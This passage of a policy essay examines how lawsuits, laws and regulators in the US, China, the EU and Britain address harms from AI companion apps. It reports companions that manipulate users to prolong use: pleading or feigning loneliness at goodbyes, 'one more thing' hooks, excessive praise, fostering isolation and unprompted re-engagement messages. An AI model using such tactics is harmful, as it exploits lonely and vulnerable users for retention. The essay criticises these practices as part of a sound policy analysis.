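Users have another interest in the sale because the company's assets include their conversations. In October, 39 states and the District of Columbia set nine conditions for anyone acquiring the platform and its users' data. According to *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* (Rijo, 2026), the company's draft sale contract contained none of them. Under the draft, objections or investigations by attorneys general also would not count as a serious problem with what the buyer was getting. The court could still impose conditions when it approves the sale.

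On 18 November, a government official who oversees bankruptcies appointed an ombudsman to look after consumers' privacy. Two days later, the states asked the judge to exclude certain sensitive data and the models trained on it from the sale. Deleting a child's conversations does not remove what a model learned from them. Jones supports the states' request, noting that the Federal Trade Commission has ordered companies to destroy models built with improperly obtained data.

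Character.AI says it will not transfer the accounts or data of users under 18 to the buyer, but will transfer adults' information so that they can keep their characters and chat histories. This meets part of the states' concern, and many attached users would be distressed to lose that history. But the sale includes the models, and the announcement does not mention removing what they may have learned from minors.

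### What lawsuits reach and what they miss

Lawsuits work best when one identifiable person has suffered a grave injury and left a detailed record of the conversations that came before it. They are valuable for more than compensation because, as Chambers points out, even a company that eventually wins may have to hand over documents about its design decisions, internal tests and risk assessments. A settlement usually ends that process, which is a loss to the public even if it is the right choice for a grieving family.

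The law is much less suited to small losses spread across many people. If a companion leads five million users to lose $20 worth of time each, the total loss is $100 million, but no user has a claim worth a lawyer's fee. A class action combines many people's claims, but a court will usually allow one for damages only if the questions common to all the claims outweigh those specific to each person. That test is harder to meet when users claim that a companion displaced their friends, because whether it did depends on each user's life.

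Proof of causation is an even deeper problem. A plaintiff in a civil case must normally show that the defendant's conduct more likely than not caused the injury. Suppose a share *p*₁ of people develop a problem with one design and a smaller share *p*₀ would have developed it with a safer one. If the riskier design never protects anyone, the chance that it caused a particular person's problem is:

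(*p*₁ − *p*₀) / *p*₁

The chance that a design caused a particular user's harm exceeds one half only if the design more than doubles the risk. In Kirk and colleagues' study, roughly 25% of people with a warm model and 21% of people with a cold one showed signs of dependency. If someone in the warm group showed these signs, the chance that the warmth caused them is therefore (25 − 21) / 25, or about one in six. Even for warmth and personal conversation combined, the chance is only about one in three.

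A warm design could therefore leave many additional people wanting a chatbot more while enjoying it less, but none of them could prove from the trial results alone that the design had caused this in them. Some might have better evidence in their own chat histories. Even so, few would win, because courts don't ordinarily compensate that kind of injury.

Two kinds of claim avoid part of this difficulty. The first is unjust enrichment, which concerns what the company gained rather than what the user lost, so it could suit a service that charges everyone the same monthly fee. Garcia argued that Character.AI had unjustly enriched itself by taking her son's subscription fees and using his data to hold his attention. The judge let the claim proceed, but Goldman objects that almost every business uses customers' data to encourage them to return.

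States can also sue over deceptive claims, generally without proving that any particular person was injured. Their cases against OpenAI are therefore better suited to addressing widespread effects than a family's suit is. But deception claims depend on what the company promised. A company that advertises a clingy companion and delivers one may not have deceived anyone, even if its users see their friends less.

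## Laws, regulators and duties to report

A legislature can act on a harm that is small for each person but affects millions, without any of them having to prove it in court. It can ban a design, or require a company to study the design's effects and report them to a regulator. So far, legislatures have mostly required AI companion companies to tell users that the companion is software and to have a plan for users who mention suicide. A company can follow both rules and still give its companion whichever personality retains the most users.

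### The main laws

New York's companion law, *New York Senate Bill S3008C* (2025), took effect on 5 November 2025, according to Nelson Mullins' *New York Laws “RAISE” the Bar in Addressing AI Safety*. It applies to systems that remember earlier conversations, ask unprompted questions about emotions and keep up a dialogue about personal matters. A system must do all three to be covered, so a company could escape the law by stopping its companion from asking unprompted questions about emotions. The attorney general can seek up to $15,000 for each day of a violation, and the money goes to a suicide prevention fund.

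California's SB 243, *Companion chatbots* (2025), has applied since January 2026 to chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for an injunction, legal fees, and the greater of their actual losses or $1,000 per violation. The fixed sum helps people whose injury is hard to price, though they still have to show that the violation injured them. Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* notes that this right to sue has drawn attention because the damages could be large.

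Connecticut enacted SB 5, the General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026), on 27 May 2026, the law firm Hunton reports. The act's companion rules take effect on 1 January 2027, and only the attorney general can enforce them, treating violations as unfair trade practices. Laws in Oregon and Washington take effect the same day, according to Just Security's *China's First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line*.

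China's Interim Measures took effect on 15 July 2026. They cover services that imitate a person's character and offer the public continuing emotional interaction, according to City-Yuwa's full Japanese translation, *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026). The fines are small for a large company. Even when someone's life or health has suffered, the maximum is 200,000 yuan, or about $30,000 according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026). The greater threat is that the authorities can stop new registrations or close the service. Latham & Watkins thinks the rules are unlikely to reach providers based abroad.

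The European Union has no law specific to AI companions, but Article 5 of its AI Act has banned some manipulative AI since February 2025. The ban covers purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that materially distort people's behaviour and cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. It also covers AI that exploits vulnerabilities linked to age, disability or social and economic circumstances. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. On 11 November 2026, the European Commission proposed another law, the Digital Fairness Act.

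Britain relies on its Online Safety Act to regulate AI companions. Bennett School's *AI companions are breaking hearts. Policy hasn’t noticed* (2025) explains that the Act covers companions that let people share content, and that Ofcom, the communications regulator, treats AI-generated content like any other user content. The essay criticises this approach for addressing what chatbots say but ignoring how companies design them to seem caring.

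| Law | Status in December 2026 | Covers | Protects adults? | Addresses retention design? | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York S3008C | In force | Chatbots that simulate a sustained relationship | Yes | No | None |
| California SB 243 | In force | Chatbots able to meet social needs | Partly | No | Crisis referrals and protocols, to the Office of Suicide Prevention from July 2027 |
| Connecticut SB 5 | Companion rules start in January 2027 | Chatbots able to sustain a relationship | Partly | For minors only | None, but companies must publish their crisis protocol |
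| China's Interim Measures | In force | Services offering continuing emotional interaction | Yes | Yes | Safety assessments, to provincial internet regulators |
| EU AI Act, Article 5 | In force | AI systems in general | Yes | Only where significant harm is likely | None specific to companions |
| EU Digital Fairness Act | Proposal | Businesses selling to consumers | Yes | Yes | Not settled |
| UK Online Safety Act | In force | Services where users share content | Mainly from illegal content | Not directly | None specific to companions |

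The definitions matter because most people who use AI for companionship use a general-purpose assistant. New York's law excludes systems that companies primarily design and market for efficiency, research or technical help, so OpenAI could argue that it does not cover ChatGPT. California's excludes only bots that people use solely for such purposes. Connecticut's also exempts a developer that supplies a model to another company, to the extent that the developer doesn't alone decide how the model is used. The company running a companion app would have to follow the rules, but the developer of the underlying model might not.

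### Notices that the companion is software

These notices are similarly worded, but the rules on when they must appear and who must see them differ. New York requires one at the start of a conversation, at most once a day, and another every three hours. California requires one for adults only if a reasonable person would mistake the chatbot for a human, but requires a reminder every three hours for users the company knows are minors. Connecticut has a similar test and lets companies choose between a permanent label and repeated notices, which must appear hourly for minors. China requires companies to tell all users that they are talking to AI and to remind them of the time after every two hours of continuous use.

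Few people will see the later reminders. Claypool puts average daily use of Character.AI at up to 93 minutes, so the average user would not reach two hours, let alone three, even in one sitting. The very heavy users who do see the reminders are also the people most likely to know already that the companion is software.

Knowing that they are dealing with an AI doesn't seem to protect people much. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, flattering advice swayed people even when they were told it came from an AI. The Bennett School quotes a Reddit user who says of an AI partner, "I don't doubt the reality of my relationship with her". One quotation proves little, but it fits the other evidence.

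A notice could also backfire by making users, especially socially anxious ones, confide more. Some people presumably find it easier to admit something shameful to a machine than to a person who might repeat it. For a bereaved man with nobody else to talk to, an hourly reminder that his companion isn't real might only be painful.

None of this evidence comes from testing the notices these laws require, which interrupt a long conversation with a companion the user already knows. Companies could test them by randomly giving consenting users no reminder, a reminder that the companion is AI, or a reminder of how long they have been talking. The time reminder may work better, because people lose track of time more easily than they forget that the companion is AI. Until someone runs such a trial, there is a good case for clearly telling users once that the companion is AI, but only a weak one for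 repeating it every hour.

A notice gives a company no reason to change its metric. The company could A/B test the wording and keep the version that loses the fewest users.

### Crisis protocols

New York, California and Connecticut all require a protocol for users who express thoughts of suicide or self-harm, including referral to a crisis service. Connecticut's protocol must also cover users who express a risk of imminent violence, and it must provide a further referral, consistent with clinical best practice, if a user mentions the danger again. China goes further by requiring the company to step in and contact the user's guardian or emergency contact if the user is clearly in a life-threatening state.

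The Chinese rule could save lives, but it could also keep people from confiding in the companion at all. A young woman who fears her family may say nothing if she knows the app might call them.

These laws require a company to know whether its companion recognises a crisis, so it has to measure safety as well as retention. California also requires companies to report how many referrals they issued in the previous year. That number is hard to interpret on its own, because an app that made 5,000 referrals may have more users in distress than one that made 500, or may be better at detecting them. The share of crisis messages that received a proper response would be more useful. In the logs of 19 people harmed by chatbots, for example, that share was 56%.

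### Bans on manipulative design

Connecticut comes closest among these American laws to regulating how companies use engagement. For users it knows or has reason to believe are under 18, a company must take measures to prevent a list of manipulative techniques intended to prolong use. These include:

- simulating loneliness, guilt or abandonment when the user wants to leave
- excessive praise
- output designed to isolate the user from family or friends
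- suggesting that the user should come back often
- asking for a purchase to keep the relationship going

The law also requires companies to take measures against optimising engagement in ways that disregard these limits. A company could still compare versions of a companion by how well they retain users, but it would first have to reject any version that pleads with children to stay.

Two phrases weaken the rule. It covers techniques "intended to extend interaction", and a companion may have learned to plead with users through training without anyone at the company intending it. A court could infer intent if the company kept the behaviour after learning of it, but the attorney general would have to argue for that inference. The company's measures must also "meet or exceed industry standards", which requires little if those standards are poor.

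It is also unclear how the rule applies to the hook, the most effective tactic in the experiments on farewells, in which the companion says it has one more thing to tell the user. This isn't simulated distress, so the attorney general would probably have to show that the company designed the line to discourage the user from taking a break.

An earlier version of California's SB 243 would have required companies to take reasonable steps to stop companions from giving users rewards at unpredictable times, according to a California State Assembly analysis from July 2025. Slot machines also give rewards unpredictably, and people keep playing because the next win could come at any moment. The earlier version would also have required regular independent audits with published summaries. Trade groups including TechNet opposed the bill. The final law contains neither the limit on rewards nor the audit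 requirement.

#### China's ban on inducing dependence

China's rules apply to adults as well as children. Article 10 forbids companies from making it a goal of the service to replace social contact, control users' psychology or induce addiction. Article 19 requires the service to provide an easy exit and to stop promptly when a user asks to leave, for example by typing a keyword. It may not obstruct the exit by continuing the conversation. That would ban the pleading replies that De Freitas and colleagues recorded, whether or not anyone intended them. A regulator could test compliance with Article 19 by sending a service a few hundred scripted goodbyes.

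Article 8 is harder to apply. It forbids excessively catering to users, inducing emotional dependence or addiction, and damaging users' real relationships, but translations disagree about whether these are separate violations. City-Yuwa's version reads as one sequence, in which the catering induces dependence and so damages relationships. A regulator might then have to show that a companion displaced someone's friends, for which the evidence is limited. Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026) separates the parts with "or", so showing that a companion induced dependence would be enough.

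Chen Liang, a Chinese law dean quoted by Economic Information Daily, expects the rules to move companies away from maximising engagement. The companies behind China's two largest consumer AI apps, Doubao and Qwen, initially responded by shutting down the characters their users had built. Just Security reports that they did so around the day the rules took effect, with about ten days' notice. Some users who had modelled their characters on dead relatives or partners mourned the characters on social media, while some parents of young children were relieved.

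ByteDance, which owns Doubao, directed users to Maoxiang, its separate companion app. Many smaller apps kept running. Doubao had about 345 million monthly users in March 2026, so even if only a small share had built a character, the rule probably caused more sudden losses than any update to Replika. The regulators had set out to protect users from dependence, but the companies left the most dependent users to cope with the loss. Article 20 requires advance notice when a service closes, but no help for the people who relied on it.

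Article 8 also forbids content that incites subversion of the state or conflicts with "socialist core values". A government with the power to supervise what companions say about loneliness can also use it to supervise what they say about politics. Democracies could adopt the rule on exits without these bans on political content.

#### Europe's ban and its proposed off switch

According to the Bennett School's essay, AI companions escape the EU's AI Act partly because its prohibited practices focus on workplaces and schools. The ban on emotion recognition is limited to those settings, but the ban on manipulation is not. Its threshold, however, is significant harm. A plea that keeps someone chatting for another minute and a half does not meet that threshold, but months of pleas that lead a vulnerable person to lose sleep and then a job might, if a regulator could prove the connection.

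The Digital Fairness Act would lower this threshold. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains that Article 10 would forbid any business from running an online interface in a way likely to deceive or manipulate consumers. The Commission could fine companies up to 6% of worldwide turnover for the most widespread violations.

*Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) points out that the proposed Act would define continuing to use a service as a "transactional decision". Consumer law could therefore apply when an AI companion's message persuades someone to keep chatting, even if they buy nothing. The paper also notes that, under the proposal's definition, vulnerability could result from personal circumstances as well as from age or disability, which could help protect someone recently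 bereaved.

The proposal would also bar companies from targeting advertisements using profiles based on sensitive data, such as information about health or sexuality. Companion users reveal a great deal of this information, so the rule could make their conversations less valuable to advertisers and weaken companies' incentive to prolong them. The Commission's impact assessment had favoured a broader ban on personalised advertising that exploits vulnerability, but the proposal's article on advertising does not include it.

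The Commission proposes letting users disable addictive features, with what Stanciuc (2026) calls an off switch in *Digital Fairness Act*. The Brussels Times' *European Commission to better protect consumers from online scams* (2026) gives endless scrolling as an example. A companion app could easily add a switch for daily rewards or unprompted messages. It is less clear whether simulated need counts as a feature, since it is part of how the companion talks.

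Domínguez de Olazábal (2026) objects in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* that the proposal leaves too much of the work to users. This is a serious problem for companions, because the people who most need the switch may feel that using it would hurt the companion. A better rule would keep such features off until the user turns them on. Companies would then learn how many people want the features, whereas users who leave them on by default may just not have found the setting.

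The European Parliament and the member states have not yet taken positions on the proposal, and companies would have 12 months to comply after it entered into force. The proposal is therefore unlikely to bind anyone before 2028.

### Age limits

China forbids companies from offering minors virtual partners or relatives, and requires a parent's consent for other companions if the child is under 14. Connecticut requires measures against romantic or sexual interaction with minors. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a broader bill restricting minors' access to companions, arguing that banning the tools would not prepare young people for a future full of AI.

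An age limit works only if the company knows how old its users are. Under California's law, many duties apply only to a user the company knows is a minor, which gives the company a reason not to check. Connecticut's phrase "has reason to believe" weakens that incentive, because a company cannot ignore a user who keeps mentioning homework and a fifteenth birthday.

Under stricter age checks, an adult may have to show identification to an app that also holds their most intimate conversations. The checks can also fail. Just Security reports that children in China can register with an adult's details, even though the country has a national identity system.

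Age limits remove children from a company's retention figures, but the company can still use those figures to choose whichever companion keeps adults using it longest.

### Tests before release and reports afterwards

China is the only country in the table that makes AI companion companies assess their services before launch. They must do so again when they add features, make major technical changes, or reach a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. The assessment covers safety measures, training data, crisis response, complaints, and how many people use the service, how long they use it and how old they are. Provincial regulators review the reports every year, and app stores must check that a companion app has completed its assessment before listing it.

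The assessment has no separate heading for dependence, as Just Security observes, so a regulator would have to infer it from figures such as time spent. Treating high use as evidence of harm repeats the mistake of treating it as evidence of benefit. A company could lower the average time spent by discouraging a contented widower from using its companion, without helping anyone who wants to stop.

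California's reports will be public but narrow. From 1 July 2027, companies must send the Office of Suicide Prevention the number of crisis referrals they issued and descriptions of their protocols. By law, the report "shall include only the information listed", so the office cannot use it to ask whether users became lonelier or more dependent. None of the companion laws in the table requires a company to report on users' regret, dependence or contact with other people.

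The law could do most to change the metric by requiring companies to publish, for each major version of a companion, figures such as how many users wish they had used it less. Companies would then have to collect these figures, and their staff would see them next to retention when choosing between versions. The regulator could ask why a company preferred a version that left more people wishing they had used it less, without having to decide how warm a companion may be.

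Such a duty should depend on a company's size. A year-long trial able to detect small effects might need to enrol about 34,000 people, which is about a third of the users of a service at China's threshold of 100,000 monthly users. A service with several million users could run such a trial easily. Smaller companies could run cheaper checks, such as testing how their companions reply when users say goodbye and asking a sample of users about regret.

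*Intimacy on Autopilot* (Branch, 2025) calls for independent testing and certification of any companion that claims to improve mental or emotional well-being. It argues that companies should not market something close to therapy while avoiding the rules for therapists. This requirement would cover Replika's advertising better than ChatGPT's because it depends on what the seller claims.

### Regulators using the powers they have

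The best-known penalty against a companion company is the €5 million fine that Italy's data protection authority imposed on Luka, the maker of Replika, in 2025 under a general privacy law. The authority found that in early 2023, when it first ordered Luka to stop processing users' data, the company had no proper legal basis for that processing and no effective age checks. The fine shows that a regulator can penalize a foreign companion company without a law specific to AI companions, but the decision did not address whether Replika's design encouraged attachment.

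As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have paid a penalty under New York's or California's companion law or China's Measures. All three are recent. The closures in China show that a rule can change companies' behaviour before anyone is fined.

In September 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered seven companies, including OpenAI and Meta, to explain how they assess the safety of chatbots that act as companions, how they limit harm to children, and how they make money from engagement. This is close to accountability in Bovens' sense, since the companies had to answer to an outside body. But the orders were for a study, and by the summer of 2026 they had led to no rule, settlement or enforcement action, according to Just Security.

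The FTC has since begun a more forceful inquiry. CBS News reported in October 2026 that the agency had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over possible consumer protection violations and was seeking documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy. A subpoena is a demand for evidence, not a finding that anyone broke the law.

The FTC can act against unfair practices as well as deceptive ones. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that its benefits don't outweigh. Under the FTC's 1980 policy statement on unfairness, a small harm to a large number of people can be substantial, which would help a case about companions, but emotional harm will not ordinarily make a practice unfair. The FTC would therefore have a stronger case over money or time that users lost to companions' manipulative replies to their goodbyes than over loneliness.

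### A federal duty of care

The GUARD Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in October 2025, would bar minors from AI companions and require companies to verify every user's age. The broader AI LEAD Act, introduced a month earlier, would let people sue AI developers under federal product liability law, but neither bill has become law.

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *It's Time for Accountability* (30 November 2026) proposes a duty of care towards minors. Developers and the companies that deploy chatbots would have to take precautions against reasonably foreseeable harm to children when they design, develop and operate their products. They would also have to evaluate the products for children's safety and publish the results, and courts could hold them responsible when harm occurred.

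The group argues that voluntary commitments are too easy to abandon, and says that large AI companies have kept only half of the general safety commitments they made to the White House in 2023. It also cites leaked documents that describe Meta training chatbots to message users first to "improve re-engagement and user retention". Under a duty of care, Meta would have to show that it had considered how those messages might affect a lonely 13-year-old.

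Requiring companies to publish evaluations is as important as imposing a duty of care. The duty alone could discourage a company from measuring harm, because an internal study that found harm would become evidence against the company. If every company has to run the tests, none can protect itself by avoiding them. Companies would then have to judge a new version by its safety results as well as its retention.

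A law that limits the duty to minors is easier to pass, but it leaves out most of the people described in the research on dependence. Just Security argues that American law should instead treat emotional dependence as a risk at every age. A duty of loyalty would protect adults even more broadly, because a company would have to justify a message by its value to the user. None of the laws in the table imposes such a duty on companion companies.

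Companies can fairly object that "reasonable care" is vague. Nobody knows exactly how much affection is too much, and the closures in China show that companies may shut services down when they have to guess. Lawmakers could reduce the uncertainty by naming a few practices that always breach the duty, such as refusing to let a user leave. They could also presume that a company took reasonable care if it ran the required tests and acted on the results, unless someone proves otherwise.

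Free speech is a greater obstacle in the United States. A law against simulating loneliness restricts what a companion may say, so companies are likely to challenge it under the First Amendment. The federal government may also challenge it. The law firm Nelson Mullins reports that an executive order of December 2025 directed the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws, partly on First Amendment grounds. Rules about notifications, cancellation and factual reports are probably safer from such challenges than rules about affection, though companies can also object to being forced to publish reports.

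A duty limited to children again raises the problem of age checks. A company could avoid part of this problem by removing the worst practices for all users. For example, if its companions never plead with users who say goodbye, the company doesn't need to know which users are children to protect them from that practice.

Small companies would find evaluations and legal advice harder to afford, and some might close or sell to a larger rival. But exempting them altogether would be a mistake, because a small app can harm a user as badly as a large one. Americans for Responsible Innovation warns that teenagers may also move to apps with fewer safeguards. A sensible law would require every company to meet a few basic standards, such as a working crisis protocol and an easy way to leave, and require long trials only from companies with millions of users.
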